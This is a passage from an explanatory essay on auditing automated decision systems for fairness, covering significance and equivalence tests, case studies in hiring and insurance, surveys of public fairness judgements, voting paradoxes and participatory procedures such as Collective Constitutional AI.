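Here p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator of z is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same true rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. Chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

Under that convention, an auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some that reach 1.96 by luck. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The auditor computes a p-value for each position, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal, and ranks the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest. The auditor then finds the last position whose p-value is no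 more than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank and m is the number of positions, and flags it and every position ranked before it.

| Applicants | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions that still failed for Black applicants had received about 26% of all applications from Black people. Because of the correction, another 54 positions fail for Black applicants if an auditor looks at each alone but pass if the auditor looks at all 772. Bommasani and colleagues prefer the corrected figures, but they note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

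Missing data are the main weakness of the study. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it. As a result, they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, and they expect their totals to be too low. Individual ratios could be wrong in either direction, though, if applicants who withheld their race did better or worse at the games than those who stated it.

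A constructed example with two jobs shows how pooling hides failures. A hundred people from each group apply for each job.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

Job 1 fails because of its effect on group B, and job 2 fails because of its effect on group A, but the ratio pooled across both jobs is a perfect 1.0. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point with a program that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

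Pooling jobs can also make a program fail when it would pass for each job separately. Suppose the program selects 60% of each group's applicants for job 1 and 20% of each group's applicants for job 2. If 160 of group A's 200 applicants apply for job 1, 160 of group B's 200 apply for job 2, and the rest apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B, a ratio of 0.54. Whether this indicates unfairness depends on why the two groups applied for different jobs.

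Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately, because US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job. New York City's law on hiring audits, however, appears to let a supplier merge several employers' data. Testing each position separately seems the better default, but it cannot detect when the same people are rejected for every job they apply for. Among people who applied for ten pymetrics positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce.

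The smallest unit an audit can judge is a single decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, takes the features that reveal a person's protected characteristics, resets them to the values of the privileged group, and has the program score the person again. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it. In a test on US census data, a reviewer who looked at only 5% of the decisions would have found 55% of the people whom the program had harmed. The same rescoring also defines who counts as harmed, which makes this result less impressive. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio considerably but not to the legal threshold, since features that Barach treats as merit, such as education, also differ between groups. A program could therefore pass an audit of every decision and still miss the legal threshold for its decisions as a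 whole.

### Where in the process to count

A job application usually goes through several hands, and the disparity at one point need not match the disparity at another. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, receives vacancies from employers and sends back shortlists. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022 and divided the process into seven stages:

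1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and hires.

An auditor who compared only registered candidates with hires would find little wrong. Women were 51.5% of the candidates and 49.8% of the hires, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists look different when Galdón-Clavell splits them by pay and hours.

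| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The agency passes the four-fifths rule on hiring and on part-time shortlists but fails it on full-time shortlists. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates the agency matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those it shortlisted. The main gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below 0.001.

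People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data included effectively none of them at any stage. An auditor can't calculate an impact ratio for people who never entered the process. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency had failed to register them, searches had excluded them, or somebody had cut them from the dataset.

The causes of the other gaps are also uncertain. The data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, 24% of records had no gender listed, and TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks people. The agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers after it sends a shortlist, so the reassuring figure for hiring may be the least reliable.

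The result also depended on the year of the audit. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Calculated from those rounded figures, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9. An auditor using the same metric and threshold would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to close the gap. More competition for each vacancy may account for part of the change.

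### How much disparity to accept

In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell used the American threshold of 0.8, so the shortlists for the best-paid jobs passed at 0.83 and those for mid-paid jobs failed at 0.79. She treats the threshold only as a benchmark and points out that neither EU nor Spanish law contains an equivalent number.

Jafta and colleagues give a statistical reason to distrust borrowed thresholds. They study decisions such as lending, where a person's location can reveal race or class, and they measure disparity by comparing pairs of people with similar merit:

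T = Σ wᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Δᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

The sums run over the pairs. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger when persons i and j are more alike in merit, and πᵢ is the probability that someone who lives where i lives belongs to the protected group. Δᵢⱼ is 1 if only the person from the area with more protected residents got the bad outcome, and 0 otherwise.

Even a fair lender scores above zero on this measure. Suppose it refuses each of two equally creditworthy applicants with probability 0.3, independently. The chance that it refuses only the applicant from the more protected area is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. In a segregated city, where π might differ by 0.8 between the two areas, such a pair contributes 0.21 × 0.8, or 0.168, on average before weighting. In a mixed city, where π differs by 0.1, it contributes 0.021. A fair lender in the segregated city would therefore fail a threshold that suited the mixed one.

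Jafta and colleagues therefore want regulators to standardise a procedure instead of a number. It has six steps.

| Step | What it fixes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparability | Which features make two people comparable, and how to adjust them for location | The regulator, with experts and affected people |
| 2. Fair world | How much outcomes may vary between areas in a fair system | The regulator |
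| 3. Background models | Where the protected group lives and how merit features vary by place, without using the outcomes | The auditor |
| 4. Disparity | An estimate of T together with its uncertainty | The auditor |
| 5. Calibration | What a fair system would score in this particular population | The auditor |
| 6. Report | The verdict, with the declarations from steps 1 and 2 | The auditor, for the regulator |

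The second step is the hard one. Loan defaults may cluster in a district because a factory closed there. If many residents of that district belong to the protected group, a regulator who makes no allowance for such clustering will mistake it for discrimination. But accepting any geographical pattern as legitimate will excuse real discrimination, because where the protected group lives in the city is also a geographical pattern.

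Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 people, some with fair systems and some with unfair ones, to see how often auditors would be wrong. The table shows the false alarm rates in fair cities where outcomes clustered for legitimate reasons. The target rate was 5%.

| How the auditor reached the verdict | Fair cities wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Assumed that fair outcomes depend on merit alone | 15.9% |
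| Borrowed a threshold from cities without clustering, knowing merit and where the groups live exactly | 21.0% |
| Borrowed a threshold, estimating these from data | 9.2% |
| Calibrated to the city itself, knowing these exactly | 6.2% |
| Calibrated to the city itself, estimating these from data | 3.4% |

Calibration reduces sensitivity somewhat. An auditor who had to estimate merit and residence caught 27.4% of unfair cities with the borrowed threshold and 22.4% with calibration. When Jafta and colleagues doubled the population to 1,600, the borrowed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities, even with exact knowledge.

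Two of the simulated cities can't both be judged correctly with a single threshold. The borrowed threshold was 0.0441. City A was fair but scored 0.0468, so the auditor would have flagged it, even though a fair system there could easily score up to 0.0508. City B was unfair but scored 0.0405, so the auditor would have cleared it, even though a fair system there would rarely score above 0.0396.

These are simulations, and the measure is unusual, but the argument also applies to the impact ratio for anyone who thinks fairness depends on merit. Even a perfect predictor's impact ratio depends on the base rates, so it too would change from town to town.

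The procedure makes verdicts comparable only if regulators make similar declarations. In the version with exact knowledge, the share of unfair cities that an auditor caught fell from 46.6% to 14.6% when the regulator allowed outcomes to vary on a finer geographical scale. Jafta and colleagues accept that data can't determine the right scale. They ask auditors to report what the verdict would have been under slightly coarser and slightly finer declarations, so that readers can at least see how much the verdict depends on the choice of scale.

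### How much proof, and from whom

Jafta and colleagues presume that a system is fair unless the data show otherwise. Their method detects only about one in five unfair cities, so they warn that a pass is weak evidence of fairness. Huang and Hooker reverse the presumption and require the company to show that its disparity is small.

The two approaches correspond to two kinds of statistical test. In a significance test, the auditor starts from the hypothesis that there is no disparity and looks for evidence against it. Even a large disparity can go undetected when there are few data, and a trivial one becomes significant with enough data. In an equivalence test, the auditor starts from the hypothesis that the disparity is at least as large as the tolerance, and the company passes only if the data rule this out. Drug regulators have long used such tests to establish that two versions of a medicine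 work alike. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, which is a range of values for the disparity that fit the data reasonably well. The verdict is Pass if the whole interval is within the tolerance and Fail if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the boundary, the verdict is Insufficient Information, which does not count as a pass.

The hiring program with selection rates of 50% and 38% had an impact ratio of 0.76. For such a ratio the interval is approximately

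ln(s₂/s₁) ± 1.645 × √[(1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂)]

on a logarithmic scale. A tolerance of 0.8 allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.25, so that neither group can fall too far behind the other. The verdict on the program depends on the test and on the number of applicants, even though the selection rates stay the same.

| Applicants per group | Ratio below 0.8? | Ratio below 0.8 and z at least 1.96? | 90% interval for the ratio | Equivalence verdict |
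|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | No (z = 1.7) | 0.58 to 0.99 | Insufficient Information |
| 1,000 | Yes | Yes (z = 5.4) | 0.70 to 0.83 | Insufficient Information |
| 10,000 | Yes | Yes (z = 17.1) | 0.74 to 0.78 | Fail |

With the original 100 applicants per group, an auditor using the four-fifths rule alone would flag the program, one following Bommasani and colleagues would not, and one following Huang and Hooker would ask for more data.

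The reversal gives a fair company a reason to collect more data, which under significance testing can only hurt it. If the disparity were milder, with selection rates of 50% and 45%, a plain significance test would detect no disparity with 100 applicants per group but would detect one with 10,000. The equivalence test would give Insufficient Information in the small sample and Pass in the large one, where the interval is 0.88 to 0.92.

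However, an equivalence test is only as good as its tolerance. Huang and Hooker required each Illinois insurer to meet two limits. The ratio of prices between comparable areas had to be between 0.80 and 1.25, and the gap could be no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. They took the second limit from a draft rule that Colorado's insurance regulator had written for life insurance. All 34 insurers failed, with gaps of $34 to $158 a year. Huang and Hooker write that none of the intervals comes near the upper limit on the ratio, but their full results contradict this. Judged by the ratio alone, 17 of the 34 insurers would pass, 8 would get Insufficient Information and 9 would fail. The verdict for 25 of the insurers therefore depends on the choice of a 5% limit.

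The formula for uncertainty can matter as much as the margin. Huang and Hooker also tested whether the insurers' use of local risk partly stood in for race. They estimated the effect of risk on price without and then with an indicator for mostly non-white areas, and flagged an insurer if the change in the estimate was statistically significant and larger than 10%. They flagged no insurers with the usual formula, which treats the two estimates as independent. But the estimates are correlated because they come from the same quotes, so the formula greatly overstates how much the difference between them could vary by chance. After correcting for this, Huang and Hooker flagged 16 insurers using the same data and 10% threshold.

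Huang and Hooker's audit is open to the objection that Jafta and colleagues raise against fair worlds that leave out local variation. Because the audit has only two controls, any legitimate difference in costs between areas that correlates with race will look like discrimination. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that unobserved factors may explain part of the gaps, and they present the results as an illustration of their method, not as a verdict on any company.

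Despite their different presumptions, both groups insist that auditors and regulators settle these choices before anyone looks at the outcomes, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to define thresholds before testing. But two honest auditors can set different tolerances in advance, so somebody with authority over both has to decide which differences between people are legitimate and how large a gap is acceptable.

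## What the public judges to be fair, and whether its judgements can be combined

If fairness is socially defined, the obvious way to choose a metric and a tolerance is to ask people. Researchers have done this since about 2018, mostly by paying Americans a small fee to answer online surveys. Several studies have found a clear favourite, but the favourite differs between studies.

### Which metric people choose

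Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed each participant ten imaginary people, colour-coded by race and sex, along with each person's true outcome and the predictions of two algorithms. The participant had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory. The algorithms were equally accurate overall, so they differed only in whom they got wrong and how. After each answer, a computer chose the next pair of algorithms to distinguish as sharply as possible between four metrics the participant might have in mind. The test took at most 20 questions, whereas random pairs would have taken at least 600. One hundred people took it with predictions of crime and another hundred with predictions of skin cancer.

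| Metric that fitted the participant's choices | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates (the same as predictive parity) | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates (the same as equal opportunity) | 4% | 0% |
| None with confidence | 14% | 24% |

A large majority favoured the simplest metric for both crime and cancer, although Srivastava and colleagues had predicted that people would want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. In the crime version, support was similar among liberals (80%) and conservatives (74%).

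The display may have helped produce this result. Anyone looking at ten coloured figures can see at once that an algorithm predicts that only the Black women will reoffend. To compare false negative rates, they must find the people who did reoffend and count how many the algorithm missed. Srivastava and colleagues checked for this effect with a second version that did the calculations for the participant. It matched 17 of 20 people with demographic parity for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. They regard the results as confirmation, although the cancer figure is less than half.

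Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, framed the choice differently and got a different answer. They told 502 American crowd workers that a city was considering a program to decide who gets bail. Each participant saw bar charts of two models, and each model treated Black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another. The study used four respects, which were accuracy, the false positive rate (here, the share of defendants wrongly refused bail), the share granted bail, and whether the model used race. Pairing them gives six trade-offs, each with two versions depending on which race was worse off.

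People preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy by 54% to 15% when white defendants were worse off under the unequal rates, and by 57% to 18% when Black defendants were. The rest were unsure. They also preferred equal false positive rates to equal shares granted bail (demographic parity) by 47% to 16% in the version where white defendants were worse off, but neither option had a clear lead in the other version. Harrison and colleagues suspect that their results conflict with those of Srivastava and colleagues because the two teams displayed the models differently, since a bar chart of false positive rates saves people from having to count them.

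The wording may also matter, because Srivastava and colleagues asked what was "discriminatory", while Harrison and colleagues asked separately about bias and fairness. In Harrison and colleagues' study, 39% of participants rated at least one model as largely unbiased but not fair. One explained that a model which wrongly refused bail to 35% of each race was even-handed but made too many mistakes. In eight of the twelve versions, most people preferred a human judge to either model, which an auditor would not learn by asking only about metrics.

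In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the most popular way to divide money between two loan applicants was in proportion to their repayment rates, a compromise that few audits can offer. In the study's scenario, a loan officer has $50,000 and each applicant wants all of it. If one applicant repays 70% of loans and the other 40%, the officer could give everything to the first, give each $25,000, or divide the money proportionally, into about $31,800 and $18,200. In a first experiment, 200 Americans rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one whatever the repayment rates. In a second, 1,800 people who also learned the applicants' race favoured the proportional split in nearly every comparison.

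Race did affect how people compared an equal split with giving everything to a much more reliable applicant. They rated giving everything to that applicant as fairer, but only if the applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues see some support for affirmative action in this. Their main result is hard to apply to hiring, because an employer can't split one job between applicants in proportion to merit. The nearest equivalent is a lottery weighted by merit, which they did not ask about. The proportional split was also the middle option of the three, which may have made it attractive.

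A more recent study, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people's preferences depend on what they know about the groups. The study surveyed 85 people, most with some technical background, in the winter of 2023–24 about a program that detects cancer in two races. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

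When the separate models were equally accurate, people gave the highest fairness ratings to the systems that treated both races equally. When the separate models differed in accuracy, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. This is strange, because the system with 88% accuracy for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A, so one would have expected people to rate it clearly fairer. Its average rating was instead slightly lower, though the gap was not always statistically clear. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a baseline and judged any departure from it as a distortion.

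Tong and colleagues kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey. Many had dropped out, but the researchers also excluded people whose answers to repeated questions differed by more than 1.5 points on average, on a seven-point scale. Excluding them is a sensible way to find out what attentive people think, but it also removes some of the inconsistency that an auditor who relied on public opinion would have to deal with.

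These studies concern different decisions, so people could reasonably want different metrics in each. But Srivastava and colleagues and Harrison and colleagues both asked Americans on the same website about predictions for criminal defendants, and demographic parity won easily in one study and lost or tied in the other. If a survey is used to choose the metric, its designer has a good deal of influence over the choice.

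### Which information people accept

People may find it easier to say what information a program should use than to choose between error rates. For the revised version of *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues surveyed 329 Americans in December 2021 about eight facts that a program like COMPAS might use in bail decisions. Participants rated the fairness of using each fact from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

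Conservatives found almost everything fairer to use than liberals did. Each step on a five-step scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative" added 0.24 points on average. The table shows the study's regression predictions at the two ends of the scale for its reference group (respondents aged 18 to 24, not white, not male and without a degree).

| Fact about the defendant | Very liberal | Very conservative |
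|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Age | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Gender | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Race | 1.1 | 1.8 |

People of different politics rank the facts in nearly the same order, from prior offences at the top to race at the bottom, but they differ over where acceptable facts end and unacceptable ones begin. If a rule allowed any fact rated above 4, people at both ends of the political scale would accept prior offences and reject race, but they would disagree about juvenile misdemeanours. This disagreement is much milder than one over which metric to use, and easier to settle by a vote.

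Ratings also differed by experience. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than people who had not. Only 15% of the sample had attended one, even though the researchers had looked for people with experience of the justice system. We can't tell from the survey whether attending a hearing changed their minds, since people who attend bail hearings may differ in other ways.

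*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) helps to explain the shared order. It found that people judge the fairness of using a fact about a defendant partly by whether it is relevant and reliable and whether the defendant had any control over it. These are partly empirical matters, so new evidence can change a judgement of fairness without any change in values. Harrison and colleagues cite a related finding that only about a fifth of people thought it fair to use race unconditionally, but 42% thought it fair if it made the predictions more accurate.

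### Ordinary people as auditors

Two studies from 2026 asked members of the public to do part of the auditor's job. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people assess 13 government systems, such as programs that allocate public housing or detect immigration fraud. Each participant assessed up to three systems and rated how risky a mistake would be on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy. Ratings varied by system but not by participants' age, sex, income or education, and they tended to rise with the severity the researchers had assigned to each system.

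Jackson and colleagues conclude that ordinary people adjust their judgements to the context in a principled way. The ratings support this, but they measure danger, not fairness. Two people can agree that a mistake about immigration fraud would be grave and still disagree about whose errors the program should equalise.

The participants also seemed to agree on general principles. 79% said that systems should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities, and 74% rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data. But while 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus on their main goals and not consider either. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39.5% agreed with both statements. Some of the consensus therefore reflects a tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented.

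The preparation may have shaped the answers as well. Everyone had to watch a video about bias in AI and pass a short quiz on it. They then read example answers from Eric, a fictional social worker concerned about housing insecurity. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Eric may have steered people towards social equity.

Even after this training, participants named, on average, only about half of the groups that the researchers expected them to identify as vulnerable. They named gender in 50% of the cases where the researchers thought it relevant, age in 43% and parental status in 29%. An auditor who takes the list of groups from the public will therefore not test for disparities affecting groups that the public overlooks.

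The public also does not necessarily worry most about the largest disparities. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had a language model play characters of different races, gender identities and political views. The characters chose between two actions in everyday situations, such as whether to fill in the census online or on paper. Alexander and colleagues found 506 statistically significant disparities, each measured as the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which groups chose an action. In August and October 2026, 500 Americans made 8,010 choices between pairs drawn from 306 of these disparities, each time choosing the one that more deserved a review.

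For political views, larger disparities got somewhat higher priority, with a correlation of 0.26. For race and gender identity, the correlations were near zero, at 0.04 and 0.06. These figures may understate the link between disparity size and priority, since every case already had a sizeable disparity. Participants gave more weight to whether the stakes were high and whether every character from a group made the same choice, which many found implausible.

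Participants' explanations show why a case given low priority isn't necessarily harmless. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it was what a woman would do. Some participants accepted disparities because they matched the participants' own stereotypes, and a few objected to disparities because they didn't. An auditor who followed such judgements would risk approving the most familiar stereotypes.

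Individual participants hardly agreed with each other. When different people saw the same pair of cases, they chose the same one 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But their pooled choices placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, a total of 70, when chance would have produced about 17. A large enough crowd can therefore produce a fairly stable ranking even if few of its members share it.

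### Whether these answers amount to a norm

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to the whole approach. It disputes the assumption, in work like that of Srivastava and colleagues, that people judge fairness well enough for their answers to serve as a kind of "ground truth" for choosing between metrics. The participants who endorsed stereotypes are evidence for this objection. Srivastava and colleagues could reply that people who live with a program's decisions have a right to be heard even if they sometimes judge badly. That is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't make their answers correct.

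In Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on what people expect of each other. These studies measured participants' personal beliefs, and none asked what they thought others would do or approve of. Such beliefs can be a poor guide to the norm, as with the Oregon landlords.

It is also unclear whose beliefs these studies measure. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United States, only four covered several countries, and 11 concerned criminal justice. The participants are unusual even among Americans. In Srivastava and colleagues' study, 74% were liberal, compared with about a third of the population. This evidence gives little indication of whether a verdict based on public opinion in one country would hold in another.

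The experiments provide even less evidence about stability over time. None of those described here put the same questions to comparable samples year after year. The closest to a repetition is the bail survey of December 2021, in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked about the same eight facts as an earlier study and found a similar order. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers one decision in one country over a few years. There is no such series for the choice between metrics, and a change of display can reverse the result within a year. An auditor who saw opinion move between two surveys would have trouble telling whether the norm had changed or the questionnaire had caused the shift.

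### From many rankings to one

Even if better surveys solved all these problems and revealed exactly how each person ranks the metrics, somebody would still have to combine the rankings, and there may be no majority view. Suppose three voters have to choose a metric for the hiring program described earlier.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
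| Ben | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Chloe | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |

Ana and Chloe prefer demographic parity to equal opportunity. Ana and Ben prefer equal opportunity to predictive parity. Ben and Chloe prefer predictive parity to demographic parity. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, so whichever metric the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

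If the voters compare two metrics first and then compare the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair they compare first. The program satisfies equal opportunity but neither of the other two metrics, so the order of the votes determines whether it passes.

| First vote | Winner | Winner of the second vote | Verdict on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | Fail |
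| Equal opportunity or predictive parity | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity | Fail |
| Predictive parity or demographic parity | Predictive parity | Equal opportunity | Pass |

A chairman who knew the voters' preferences could get either verdict. A Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, ends here in a three-way tie. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people compare those two, and not simply follow one person.

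Arrow's theorem shows that such trouble is possible, not that it is common. Harrison and colleagues compared their four properties in pairs and found no clear cycle. Equal false positive rates beat equal accuracy in both versions and beat equal shares granted bail in one, and most of the other contests had no clear winner. So a narrow majority might well settle on a metric for bail decisions. Harrison and colleagues doubt that a developer should choose a metric this way, because a bare majority leaves many people unhappy.

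Voters can choose a tolerance more easily, because tolerances lie on a line. Suppose five people want the minimum impact ratio to be 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and each prefers values closer to their own. Then 0.80, the median, wins against any alternative, because three of the five prefer it to anything lower and three prefer it to anything higher. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot arise when preferences have this shape.

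The disagreement over bail decisions is roughly of this kind. If everyone ranks the facts in the same order and differs only in where to draw the line, the median person's line gives a consistent majority answer for every fact. It would therefore make sense to ask the public about tolerances and permissible information before metrics, where opinions are less orderly and the questions are harder to understand.

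### Majorities and minorities

A consistent majority can still be unjust to the people an audit is supposed to protect. The 15% who had attended a bail hearing took a stricter view of juvenile records than everyone else, and the other 85% would outnumber them in a simple vote. Alexander and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their rankings. Their characters who were neither male nor female repeatedly chose the more private option, and all of them made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. Participants ranked the name-tag case 276th of 306, and gender cases in general came last. Alexander and colleagues therefore warn that pooled rankings can hide minority views and shouldn't count as a final assessment of harm.

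One remedy is to require support within each group. For example, a town might have two possible rules for a housing program, with 80% of its people in one group and 20% in another.

| | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Overall support | Product of the two groups' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Rule 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

Rule 1 is more popular overall, but multiplying the two groups' levels of support puts Rule 2 well ahead. Polis, a program for large public consultations, uses a measure of this kind. Multiplying gives every group something close to a veto. A minority can use it to block a new rule that would harm them, but a majority can use it just as well to keep an old, unfair rule. The result also depends on who counts as a group. Polis forms its groups from patterns in how people vote, so a small minority with distinctive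 interests may never appear as a separate group.

For this reason, no voting method can replace a decision about rights. Someone has to decide in advance which protections cannot be put to a vote, and in most countries discrimination law already sets some of these protections.

### Procedures that give people a say

Surveys collect opinions from people who have no power over the result, but Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) argue in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their idea of fairness for the context and give the people affected a way to accept or reject it. They ask "whose version of fair" engineers are building in, and worry that any engineer with a dataset can decide this alone. Three experiments with public participation show how far organisations have gone towards meeting this demand.

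The most direct attempt to combine people's judgements was WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. The charity had to decide which organisation should get each donation. The neediest recipients were often further away, so it had to balance fairness against convenience. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers used their choices to model each participant's preferences. For every new donation, the system combined the models' rankings by Borda count. Participants also decided how much weight each group's rankings should have, and they gave the most to the charity's staff.

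In tests on past donations, the resulting algorithm sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers travel further on average. The method changed the allocation rule itself, which surveys never do. But the algorithm produced a list of recommendations, and a member of the charity's staff still chose the recipient. The method also suits a small organisation whose donors and recipients can be found and interviewed. It would be much harder to find and interview everyone who might apply for a job through a national recruitment website.

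A citizens' jury consults fewer people in more depth. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and health researchers in Manchester convened two juries with 36 members in all. Each jury met for five days, heard expert witnesses and discussed whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants, the jurors put accuracy first. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much importance. A jury could consider fairness metrics in the same way, although these two did not, and five days would be enough time to explain a false positive rate properly. The juries' conclusions informed the regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions, but the regulator and its partners wrote the guidance and were free to depart from what the jurors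 had said.

Collective Constitutional AI was much larger. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Polis and looked for statements supported across its opinion groups. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as the other.

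The requirement of support across groups worked as intended, but it left out some of the questions auditors most need answered. For example, people disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so the final document took neither side. A procedure that keeps only what everyone can accept tends to produce general principles like "Be impartial" rather than a choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity.

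Anthropic also kept control of the process. Its researchers and their partners decided whom to invite, which statements to remove as duplicates or irrelevant, how much support a statement needed, and how to turn the statements into instructions for training. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to its own list. It did not adopt the public's document as a whole.

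In all three cases, the organisation that invited the public could set the result aside. People could speak before the decision but could not reject it afterwards, which falls short of what Skirpan and Gorelick ask for. A more practical problem for an auditor is that another charity or another sample of 1,000 people might have reached a different conclusion. Of the three procedures, only the citizens' jury put its questions to a second group. A criterion from public participation is therefore best reported like any other measurement, with its date, its source and a record of who took part, what the organisers asked and how they combined the votes.

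## What happens to audits when fairness norms change

A criterion tied to a particular date can also become outdated. Since the 1960s, lawmakers, courts and professional bodies have several times changed their minds about whether a practice was fair, even though the practice had not changed. An audit report written before such a change is awkward to use afterwards because its verdict may no longer be correct, even though its figures still are.

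### Rival definitions of a fair test

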